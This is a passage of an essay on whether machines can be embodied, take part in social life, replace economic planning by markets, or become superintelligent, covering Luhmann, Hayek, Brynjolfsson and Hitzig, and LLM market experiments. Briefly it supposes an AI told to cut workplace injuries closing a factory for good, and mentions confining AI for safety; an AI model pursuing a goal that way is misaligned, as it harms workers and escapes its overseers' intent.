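Protein folding has since become an example in Kurzweil's favour. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Its neural network processes the whole chain at once instead of fitting together separately solved pieces. AlphaFold doesn't physically fold proteins, so it doesn't refute Denton's contrast between a protein and a gear, but it shows that a computer can model wholes of this kind.

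Engineers have also partly copied organisms' ability to recover from injury. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged the legs of a six-legged robot. Without repairing them, the robot found a new way to walk in less than two minutes by trying out gaits it had already explored in simulation. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, note that robots can reuse their remaining parts but can't yet grow new ones.

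Jaeger says that a program would have to produce its own hardware to overcome this limit, and that the necessary materials don't exist. But a single robot may not have to make its own hardware. If robots ran the mines, chip factories and power stations that robots depend on, the whole industry would produce its own parts, as a cell does. No such system exists, because people still do much of that work, but building one looks like an engineering problem.

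Jaeger has since turned to the transhumanist hope of gradually replacing the body with machine parts. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), his paper *The Cyborg Myth* argues that people can't do this seamlessly. Autopoiesis suggests this is because a patient's cells can't rebuild artificial parts. Doctors already fit artificial hips and hearts, but each one leaves the body with one more part that somebody else must maintain.

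### Embodiment without limbs

Many researchers, including the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, think that intelligence needs a body that interacts with the world. Beaulieu and Kriegman doubt that giving a machine arms and legs meets this need. Like a program that labels photographs, a walking robot turns inputs into outputs by rules, and its designers decided what it can sense and how it can move. Beaulieu and Kriegman call such robots "glamour muscles" because the robots copy the look of life but take no part in their own design or upkeep.

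Beaulieu and Kriegman call a system embodied if its actions can change the system itself, including what it can sense, and if it acts to keep itself from falling apart. A phone fails this test. Its owner can program it to warn of a low battery, but if the battery runs out, the phone will work just as well after charging the next day.

An experiment by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask came closer. Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution by passing electric current through it, and gave more current to the threads whose output responded to sound. The threads developed into a vibration sensor, although Pask had not designed any part of them to detect sound.

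This definition doesn't require movement through space, so Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a computer program could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. They suggest that a language model has something like a body in language if it helps change how people use words, instead of only learning how they already use them. They don't say that current models meet their full definition, and a chatbot whose owner can restore it from a backup doesn't face the risk of destruction that they think matters.

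### Robots at work

Robots are improving even though they don't meet any of these definitions. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. However, a production line is orderly, with the same few things mattering every day, and a 96% success rate still means about one failure in 25 attempts.

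In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn joints and slippery floors, but the result is still evidence against the idea that only a mind that grew up in a body can learn to control one.

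Neither result shows whether a robot can have goals of its own, because people chose the tasks. Bruiger doubts that anyone should want such a robot, because buyers want a tool that serves their purposes, and a machine with its own needs would have purposes that might conflict with theirs. Roli and colleagues agree and warn that people might not be able to control a machine that really chose its own goals.

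## Can a machine take part in social life?

A robot that packs car parts does what its operators set it to do, but it hasn't agreed to. A human packer has signed a contract, may complain about the shift, and can expect blame for going home early. Several sociologists and philosophers think that arrangements like these hold a society together and processors can't produce them just by passing messages.

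Taking part in social life involves predicting what people will say and being answerable for what you say. A close friend may predict that you will go to a wedding, but only you can accept the invitation. If you accept and then stay at home, you have let the couple down, while your friend has only made a wrong prediction.

### Information, utterance and understanding

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that a society consists of communications, and that people and their thoughts belong to its surroundings. On his account, each communication joins three things:

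1. Information is what someone says, selected from everything there was to say.
2. Utterance is the choice to say it, in a certain way and at a certain moment.
3. Understanding occurs when somebody distinguishes the information from the utterance.

Suppose a guest says, "It's cold in here." The information is that the room is cold, and the utterance is the guest's choice to mention this to the host. A host who understands can respond to the information by checking the thermometer or to the utterance by apologising. If the guest only shivers, the host still learns that the room is cold, but there is no communication because the guest has uttered nothing.

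A host may take a guest's casual remark as a complaint. Luhmann counted even this misunderstanding as understanding, because the conversation can continue and the host's reply shows the guest how the host took the remark. Communications lead to further communications in this way, a process Luhmann called "autopoiesis", a term he borrowed from biology. A court ruling, for example, relies on earlier rulings and gives later courts something to cite.

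Like Shannon, Luhmann treated information as a selection from possibilities, but he denied that communication moves a thought from one head to another. Counting bits can't distinguish the guest's remark from a thermometer reading of the same length. But the guest, unlike the thermometer, could have kept quiet, so the host can ask why the guest spoke. Luhmann's idea of utterance therefore includes answerability, which Shannon's theory leaves out.

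Elena Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, uses Luhmann's account to argue that algorithms can take part in communication without being intelligent. Her article succeeds if readers use it to form their own thoughts, even if they don't share hers, so a partner with no thoughts at all could communicate too. When a chatbot gives an answer that nobody has written before, Esposito says the user is communicating with the algorithm, not with the people who wrote its training text. People supply the intelligence by writing that text, tuning the program and giving it feedback.

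This explains why a chatbot can be useful whether or not it understands anything. But Esposito attributes all the understanding to the user, and Luhmann's account doesn't clearly support that. A chatbot connected to the heating may answer "It's cold in here" by apologising and turning the heating up, which responds to both the utterance and the information. Esposito can reply that understanding needs a mind, but then the next remark is no longer enough to show understanding. Programs also write to each other, and if two firms' purchasing programs agree on a delivery date, the exchange may commit both firms before any person has read it.

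Esposito's argument concerns the ability to produce fitting remarks, which language models acquire by learning to predict text. This ability doesn't make an algorithm accountable for its remarks. Esposito also concludes that fears of a machine rebellion are groundless, because algorithms have no desires. Yet she gives the example of a system that, when asked to reduce workplace injuries, suggests closing the factory for good. If that system controlled the factory, it could close it without desiring anything.

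### What a promise does

In 1986 the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. They argued that people use language above all to make commitments. If Ben says, "I'll bring the projector on Tuesday," he creates an obligation that didn't exist before. Winograd and Flores described how such a conversation develops:

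1. Ana asks Ben to bring the projector.
2. Ben promises, refuses, or offers something else, such as bringing it on Wednesday.
3. If he promises, he later reports that he has brought it, or he takes back his promise and owes Ana an explanation.
4. Ana says whether she is satisfied.

A program can keep track of these steps. Flores's company sold one called The Coordinator, which labelled office messages as requests or promises and listed the outstanding promises. But Winograd and Flores held that a computer can never make a commitment itself and can only convey the commitments of the people who design and use it.

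Bishop and Nasuto argue that what a program computes depends on the people who use it. The same program could, for example, play chess or control the lights in an art installation. But a person's raised hand can also be a vote, a greeting or a bid at an auction, depending on the social practice around it, so this dependence doesn't separate machines from people. Winograd and Flores's point about commitment is a better candidate for what does.

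In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled on whether Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger whose grandmother had died. The chatbot had said the passenger could claim a reduced fare after the journey, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. Nobody could have collected that money from the chatbot itself. Winograd and Flores's argument concerns answerability, so it would apply equally to a more fluent chatbot.

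But people could change the rules. A company has no feelings, yet it can sign contracts, owe money and lose lawsuits, because legislators gave it those powers. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because they feared manufacturers would escape liability.

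A legislature could give an AI agent a bank account and let courts fine it. A fine influences a company because its owners and managers don't want to lose money. Designers could also make an agent change its behaviour after a fine, but this wouldn't show that it minded paying or regretted breaking a promise. Making a machine legally liable therefore doesn't settle whether it can make promises as people do.

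### Plans and photocopiers

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, criticised the idea that people act by carrying out plans. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, she gave the example of a canoeist about to go through rapids. The canoeist may plan to keep left and then pass between two rocks, but has to respond to the current once in the water. The plan helps the canoeist start in a good position, but it doesn't determine each stroke.

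Suchman filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and inferred which step the users had reached from the few events it could detect, such as a pressed button. If they misunderstood an instruction but happened to press the expected button, the system moved on to the next step, and they discovered their mistake only later. A colleague standing beside them would have heard that they were confused.

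Suchman's study concerns prediction, since the copier failed when it misidentified what its users were doing. Much of the trouble came from how little it could detect. Today's AI agents can read what users write, look at the screen and revise a plan after every step. Her point about plans applies to them too, because their initial plan doesn't determine what they do.

Ordinary routines also leave room for improvisation. Noema's *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms* observes that tourists can order a meal by pointing, because shared expectations govern the routine more than words do. Schank's programs stored an outline of a restaurant meal, but such an outline doesn't cover how a diner should react when the waiter drops the soup.

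### Growing up among people

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks people learn such things only by living among others who know them. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser.

Collins later divided Polanyi's tacit knowledge into several kinds. Balancing on a bicycle is a bodily skill, and he accepted that machines can have it. Cycling in traffic also requires what he called collective knowledge, such as knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead". This knowledge varies from city to city and changes over time. In 2018 he predicted that no computer would be fluent in a natural language, or pass a demanding Turing test, unless it was fully part of human society.

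Collins's own career shows how much a person can learn from talk. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, though he did no physics himself. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions, and nine experts in the field tried to work out which answers were whose. Seven of the experts couldn't tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

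A language model learns mainly from writing, which records much of social practice, including apologies and quarrels over inheritances. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) gives this as the reason such models can imitate people, though to varying degrees. Language models became fluent without growing up in any society, so Collins was wrong to think fluency requires it.

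In 2024 he acknowledged their "startling improvements" but argued that learning from the internet differs from being raised by people. Children learn early that lying has consequences, whereas a model's developers try to correct its morals after it has learned to write. He thought this helped explain why chatbots state made-up claims as fluently as facts. He also accepted that future systems able to follow speech and recognise objects might acquire something like a childhood. This later argument is closer to answerability than his prediction about fluency, which concerned ability, because it is about whether a speaker has learned to care if a statement is true.

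### Asking a model instead of a person

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well language models can stand in for people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model was then given each transcript and asked to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answers about 81 per cent of the time, and the models matched them about 69 per cent of the time. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates adults' opinions of Canada's AI strategy, cites the ratio of these two figures, 85 per cent.

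That ratio is easy to overrate. If 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, a program that always answers yes will be right 80 per cent of the time without any information about them. When the researchers gave the model only a few facts about a person, such as age, race and politics, it still scored 71 per cent on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test in 2025. They took people who had already answered hundreds of questions and used those answers to build a language-model "twin" of each person. They then gave 19 new studies, with 164 measured outcomes, to both the people and their twins. The average correlation between person and twin was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's and were more accurate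 for educated, well-off and politically moderate participants. Language models have improved since then, but the study shows that a model that can predict what people usually say may still fail to predict what a particular person will say.

Even a perfect digital twin would only predict what a person would choose. If Ana's twin predicts that she will support a new tax, the city can't count that prediction as her vote. Ana can change her mind at the polling station, and other people can ask her to defend her choice.

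### Norms and power

Landgrebe and Smith also apply their argument about complex systems to societies, and conclude that engineers can't build machines that master social norms or morality. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they had allowed that machines might master conversation in very restricted settings.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use a gamble to show how averages can mislead. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, reaching about 2.7 times the starting sum after 20 rounds. But a typical player wins ten rounds and loses ten, and is left with about 35 per cent of the starting sum. The average is higher because a few very lucky players win so much.

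Landgrebe and Smith agree that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, whose patterns don't stay fixed. Social norms can change fast. In March 2020, people in many countries stopped shaking hands within weeks. A model trained on older text would have kept recommending a firm handshake at job interviews. Most people would have given the same advice in February, and they changed it because they heard the news. A model can also use the news if a user mentions it or if it searches the web. To show that machines lack the ability to keep up with norms, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify a change that people can follow but a machine with the same news can't.

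Engineers have proposed ways to build in this flexibility. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, suggested that robots should learn norms, apply them only in the right context and keep updating them. For example, such a robot would whisper in a library but shout if it saw a fire there.

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, agrees with the anti-reductionists that information processing "cannot account for most mental and social events", but thinks that engineers can build social machines. He criticizes cognitive science for studying one mind at a time. In his design, each agent keeps a record of the state of the world, its own intentions and those of the other agents. Two robots carrying a table, for instance, each need to know which way the other means to turn. But these records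 are symbols that a program stores and transforms by rules. The design therefore gives machines more kinds of information to process, but doesn't show that they need to do anything other than process information.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine can't have a will, so it can't will a takeover of society. However, software can exercise power without a will if an institution gives it that power. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) objects that machines in a sense already rule, because unthinking social media algorithms steer what people see.

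Australia's "robodebt" scheme did more direct harm. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated system to look for benefit overpayments. It often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on the income earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. The calculation made it look as if the student had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those with no work, and so owed money. The government demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people who didn't owe it. In 2023 a royal commission blamed ministers and senior officials for adopting the calculation and continuing to use it despite warnings that it was unlawful.

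## Can a computer replace the knowledge spread across an economy?

The robodebt calculation went wrong because it used a student's income for the whole year, when the student's right to benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Anyone who tried to run an entire economy from one office would need details of this kind about every household, workshop and mine before they went out of date. Economists have argued about whether that is possible for a century, in the socialist calculation debate.

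In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't use its resources sensibly. If the state owns all the land, machines and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Suppose planners can build a railway through a mountain or around it. The tunnel takes more explosives, and the detour takes more steel and land. Without prices, the planners can't add tonnes to hectares, so they can't tell which route costs less.

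In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself by trial and error. The board would raise the price of steel if it ran short and lower the price if unsold steel piled up. Lange later decided that trial and error was too slow. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes a passage in which Lange proposed giving the equations to an electronic computer, which would solve them in under a second, and called the market a "computing device of the preelectronic age".

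Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, had already given his best-known answer in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He wrote that planning looks like a calculation only if we assume that somebody has all the figures. In reality, they are scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which steamer is about to sail half empty.

### The price of tin

Hayek asked what happens when tin becomes scarcer. Suppose three firms each buy 100 tonnes of tin a year at $20,000 a tonne. A toymaker would switch to plastic if tin cost more than $24,000. A canner would switch to aluminium at $30,000, and an electronics firm, which needs tin for solder, would pay up to $60,000. Then a flood closes a mine that supplied 100 of the 300 tonnes.

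The three firms now compete for 200 tonnes, and the price rises. Just above $24,000 the toymaker stops buying, which leaves enough for the other two. The remaining tin goes to the firms that would find tin hardest to replace. The toymaker didn't need to hear about the flood, and would have done the same if a new factory had bought up the tin instead. Toys now use more plastic, so the price of plastic rises a little, and other users of plastic adjust.

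A planner who knew the three firms' limits could have reached the same result, but the toymaker may not have worked out the $24,000 figure until the price got close to it. The canner also has a reason to exaggerate its need if the planner takes tin from whoever needs it least. In a market, a firm that exaggerates its need has to pay for the tin.

Hayek described the price system as "a system of telecommunications", so he did not dispute that an economy processes information. He objected to doing the processing in one place. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still think of society as a computer with millions of parts.

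### Too much data, or data that don't exist yet

Martinelli points out that "planning is impossible" can mean two things. Planning may be impossible in practice, because there is too much information and it changes too quickly, or impossible in principle, because an economy isn't the kind of thing anyone can plan.

Faster computers help with the practical problem. Suppose an economy makes ten million products, and making each one uses a hundred others directly. To work out how much of each product it must make to deliver a given list of final goods, a computer can start with the list, add the inputs those goods need, then the inputs of those inputs, and so on. Each round takes about a billion multiplications. An ordinary laptop can do the few dozen rounds needed for a good answer in about a minute. Choosing the best of several ways to make each product is much harder, but the arithmetic no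 longer looks hopeless, as it did in 1920.

Electricity grids already use central computation. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* describes how American grid operators collect offers from power stations and bids from buyers, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and use a program to decide which stations should run. This is close to what Lange wanted. The program replaces haggling, but the power stations' owners still decide what to offer, using what they know about their own fuel and machines.

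Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times columnist, thinks that AI makes a socialist economy possible in this century, according to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu suggests that AI could gather prices from huge numbers of transactions and learn from them what people want and what things cost to make. Streetwise Professor replies that if AI decided who gets what, those transactions would stop, so there would be no prices to learn from.

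Supporters of planning have a partial answer. In 1993, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell proposed that workers should receive certificates for the hours they work and spend them in shops, so that planners could see how well goods like bread and shoes sell. This wouldn't produce prices for mines and machine tools, the goods Mises had worried about, because nobody would trade them.

The argument that planning is impossible in principle relies on knowledge that nobody could collect beforehand. Some of it is tacit, like a cyclist's skill at balancing, and some comes into being only when a person has to choose. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, illustrates the second kind with an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Few people could say in advance what they would pay for a can of grapefruit-flavoured sparkling water. A traveller at an airport with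 a free drinking fountain decides whether it is worth $1.99, and the same person, after a five-mile walk on a hot day, decides whether it is worth $1.49 at a café. Kiesling argues that what the drink is worth to that person isn't settled until they face the choice.

A program given the temperature and the length of the walk might still predict the purchase, perhaps before the walker had thought about it. Davidson accepts that AI can forecast demand for cold drinks. So the example shows that planners can't get this knowledge from a questionnaire, but it doesn't rule out estimating it from records of what people did on other hot days. The example is more persuasive for products that nobody has bought yet, because no such records exist.

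In *Markets and Machines* (2026), Boettke and Giguère emphasise new products. They argue that prices result from a process of discovery and are not inputs to it. When lithium becomes more expensive, for example, some firms look for substitutes, and what they find was not in any database. Davidson adds that a machine can't think outside the box, because "the AI is the box", and that AI learns only from the past, while entrepreneurs look ahead.

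That last claim is too strong, because the mathematical proofs of 2026 weren't in any training text either. But a computer can check a proof as soon as it is written, whereas nobody can check an idea for a new kind of shop without opening one. Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure" for this reason. A state could open trial shops too, but somebody would first have to persuade the planners. In a market, a person with an odd idea needs only savings or one willing lender, and loses that money if the idea is bad.

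Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, says that simulated prices are not market prices, because market prices come from property, exchange, profit and loss. Whether this difference matters depends on what the prices are used for. A planner who knew the three firms' limits could calculate that tin should cost just over $24,000, and that price would guide the firms as well as a market price would. But it would stay correct only as long as the planner's figures did. In a market, the firms keep correcting their own figures because mistakes cost them money.

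### What entrepreneurs do

Martinelli's argument that no AI could ever plan an economy is based on goals. A speed camera gives one fixed response to a speeding car. A chess program has a fixed goal but chooses its own way of reaching it. A person can drop the goal altogether, for example by walking out of the office to spend the afternoon by a lake. Martinelli calls only the person "proactive", and thinks entrepreneurs have to be proactive because they pursue things nobody asked for. When an entrepreneur decides to import copper, for instance, ship traffic in the Suez Canal becomes relevant. A planned economy would have managers and computers, which pursue goals that others have set, but no entrepreneurs.

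Martinelli's account of entrepreneurs makes this difference smaller. In it, they seek profit and set new goals, such as importing copper, to make it. A program told to make a profit could do the same, and could then check the traffic in the canal. Its ultimate goal would come from its owner, but that wouldn't affect anyone who bought the copper.

Martinelli sets aside the possibility that a future AGI might be proactive by citing Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible. The claim that planning is impossible in principle therefore depends on their argument, which has serious gaps. Without it, Martinelli has a good case against replacing entrepreneurs with officials, but not against replacing them with machines that act as entrepreneurs.

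### Who should own the ovens?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case that AI weakens Hayek's conclusion. They ask who should control a particular shop, van or oven, which is easier to analyse than whether a government could plan everything. Their main example is a café chain, which in the simplest version has a head office and two cafés, each with a manager. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Managers will make the effort only if they expect to gain from it, and their gain depends partly on how well they would do if they fell out with head office.

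The model divides the proceeds using a standard rule called the Shapley value. Under this rule, the two managers and head office each receive what they would add on joining the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join. A manager joins last in a third of the orders, and second, right after head office, in a sixth. In the remaining half, the manager joins before head office and adds only what one café can earn alone.

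The return on a manager's extra effort depends on the arrangement. It is set to 1 when the manager works with head office and uses only one café's equipment. It is λ when head office coordinates the equipment of both cafés, and α when the manager works alone with one café's equipment.

- If head office owns all the ovens, a manager without head office has nothing to bake with. The manager's reward for extra effort is λ/6, plus a share of the whole chain's gains that is the same whoever owns the ovens.
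- If the managers own their ovens, the reward is 1/6 + α/2, plus the same share.

Head office always has more reason to make its own effort when it owns the ovens. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager working alone would get a fifth of the return (α = 0.2), this condition holds when coordination raises the return by more than 60 per cent.

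Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point. Suppose an oven is useless without knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the manager can't pass this knowledge on. Owning the oven then gives head office no bargaining power, because it can't use the oven if the manager leaves. The manager, without an oven, can't earn anything alone and so makes less effort. The managers should therefore own the ovens, as Hayek would have said.

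AI changes this if it can acquire the manager's knowledge. A program can use till receipts to learn what the neighbourhood buys, and transcripts of conversations to learn how skilled staff deal with customers. Head office can then own that knowledge as well as the ovens, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI can also increase the number of cafés that head office can keep track of. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, central ownership is certain to be better if

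λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a head office needs a λ above 6 if it can handle 20 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The model shows the direction of AI's effect, but nobody has measured λ or α for a real economy. How much local knowledge AI can extract is also uncertain. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) reports an encouraging result from simulated auctions, in which a program questions each bidder and then bids for them. An older kind of program needed about ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75 per cent of the best possible total value. A program based on a language model needed four, and one that could also ask a question in ordinary language needed two. Tacit knowledge is thus easier to draw out than Hayek could have expected, at least when the bidder has a settled preference, which Kiesling's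 walker may not yet have.

### Planning inside a market

Companies were centralising decisions long before language models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. That rise fits the model, though computers are not its only possible cause.

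Davidson would answer that these companies plan with the help of prices they didn't set. Walmart knows what flour costs because thousands of other firms buy and sell it. The economist Murray Rothbard concluded that one firm could never own everything, since it would have no outside prices to calculate with. Davidson's historical example is General Motors, which centralised many decisions in the 1920s and found in the downturn of 1924 that it lacked reliable figures for its own car sales. However, the company's president responded by requiring reports from dealers and buying data on new registrations. That is what we would expect if the difficulty was a shortage of data, so the case supports Davidson less than it first seems to.

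The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks both sides pay too little attention to power. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, he calls "AI socialism" only a superficial challenge to Hayek, partly because a planner with perfect information might still do terrible things. Stalin, he writes, had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible while millions starved. Acemoglu sees a deeper challenge to Hayek in the possibility that markets may not keep information dispersed either. If a few companies build the models that most people consult, information becomes centralised without any planner. He therefore suggests that governments may have to regulate markets to keep them decentralised, although Hayek's followers have usually cited Hayek to argue against regulation.

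Thinking Machines, an AI company, draws a different lesson from Hayek in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026). It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that a single central AI would fail for the same reason. It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. A chef inventing a dish has neither a fixed goal nor all the relevant information. The company concludes that AI should be as widely distributed as people are, and should help them develop their knowledge instead of copying it at one point in time.

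This conclusion suits Thinking Machines, which sells tools for customising models. The remark about snapshots is still a fair criticism of head offices that copy what their managers know. Tastes change, and a manager has less reason to keep learning once head office owns what they know. But a separate AI in each café, learning from that café's customers, would also keep the knowledge local, so the remedy doesn't have to be a person.

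### When machines trade with machines

The toymaker in the tin example could be a program, since the example only requires each firm to know something the others don't, decide for itself, and gain or lose by the result. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give some reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might stay decentralised. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth, and contracts between machines, like those between people, can't cover every event. They still expect more centralisation overall, partly because a single strong AI agent often does better than a team of them.

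Economists have begun to test markets of AI agents with an experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with language models. Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price, and eleven sellers each had a private minimum. Both sets of prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. In each of five rounds, a buyer could buy one item and a seller could sell one. At a price of $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, and six trades at that price produce the greatest total gain. Nobody told the traders this, but the people in Smith's experiment still found the price.

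| Traders, fifth round | Trades | Average price | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

The smallest model did best. The larger GPT-5.4 improved its offers by only a cent at a time until the round ended without a deal. Struski and colleagues had told the models to maximise profit, but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade. The failure therefore looks more like poor bargaining than an inability to use prices.

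Traders in this kind of market don't have to be clever. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had simple programs bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, and the programs still captured nearly all the possible gains. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) likewise looks for the explanation in the market's rules rather than the traders' sophistication.

Cleverness matters more when traders have to learn from one another's behaviour. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders different clues that together answered a yes-or-no question. The traders then traded an asset that would pay 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A trader who thinks the price is too low buys and pushes it up, and the others can try to work out the buyer's clue. In the typical market, the traders finally gave the right answer a probability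 of almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in a hard one and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than chance.

The hardest version required more steps of "she knows that he knows that I know" reasoning than most people can manage. Galanis tried again in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they mostly stopped being confidently wrong and settled near 0.5.

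Developers have since released stronger models, but a greater limitation is that the researchers handed out the private prices or clues in all these experiments. The experiments test whether machines can pass on scattered information, as the three firms did with tin, but not whether they can find out something that nobody knew. To test that, an agent has to run a real business. Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small online shop in 2025, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that it failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices. They add only that a much better future version is imaginable. Hayek would have wanted to see many such shops compete and the bad ones close.

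## Can superhuman intelligence grow inside a single machine?

Hayek argued that an economy's knowledge is spread among millions of people, and Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels, makes a similar argument about intelligence. In 2012 he wrote one of 26 articles in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that responded to Chalmers's argument for a singularity. Chalmers counted seven of them as wholeheartedly sceptical. Heylighen, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who wrote three of those seven, objected that intelligence is more than information processing.

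The guest editor, Awret (2012), reports in *Introduction* that Greenfield stressed understanding, which she thinks depends on consciousness, as do values and wisdom. She also considers the brain non-computational. In one thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to signals in the same way. Greenfield found this logical on paper but meaningless in reality.

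Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. Anyone who thinks intelligence is understanding can substitute that word throughout, so that people build a machine that understands as well as they do, then one that understands better, and so on. The substitution works logically, but Chalmers expected the first machine mainly because engineers could copy a brain in a computer, and Greenfield denies that such a copy would keep what matters. His argument from evolution is a stronger reply to her. Evolution produced understanding without a designer, so engineers may be able to set up another such process, whether or not the result is a computer.

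Nunn, whose theme was culture, held that information depends on its context, which makes intelligence hard to define. The same blood test result can reassure one patient and alarm another, so we can't measure how much a machine knows by counting the facts it stores. This is a problem for Chalmers, who needs a scale for comparing machines' intelligence. Dennett had made the related complaint that any scale people devise will favour human talents. Chalmers answered that such a scale would at least measure something people care about, so a machine far above us on it would still matter enormously.

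### A brain in a vat

Philosophers sometimes imagine a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat, cut off from the world. Heylighen called his article "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" because he thought a program that improved itself in isolation would be in the same position. In outline, he argued:

1. Brains evolved to guide bodies. An animal acts, senses what has changed and corrects itself, and its intelligence grows out of this exchange.
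2. The exchange needs a large, constant flow of information through senses and muscles. A sealed system doesn't have one, so it can't become intelligent in this way.
3. A system that improves itself must also tell better from worse. It needs values for that, and values come from a rich environment. Without them, its progress would level off.
4. Superhuman intelligence can therefore arise only in a form spread across the world, as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. Heylighen calls this network the "Global Brain".

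Chalmers suggested confining AI to a virtual world until people knew whether it was safe. According to Awret, Heylighen expected a confined AI to be much less capable, and doubted that engineers could simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years.

The second step is too strong for subjects like chess. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without any senses, because the rules contain everything it needed. The step is more plausible for facts about the world, which no program can deduce from nothing. Language models learned many such facts from human writing, and Heylighen can fairly count that writing as an indirect connection to the world.

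He also had a concrete idea of how a network could learn. In the mid-1990s he and Johan Bollen built a web of 150 common English nouns with random links between them. Volunteers repeatedly chose the word that seemed most closely related to the one on the screen, and the software strengthened the links they used. If someone went from one word to a second and then to a third, it also strengthened the direct link from the first to the third. Related words gradually became linked, although nobody had given the software a list of related words.

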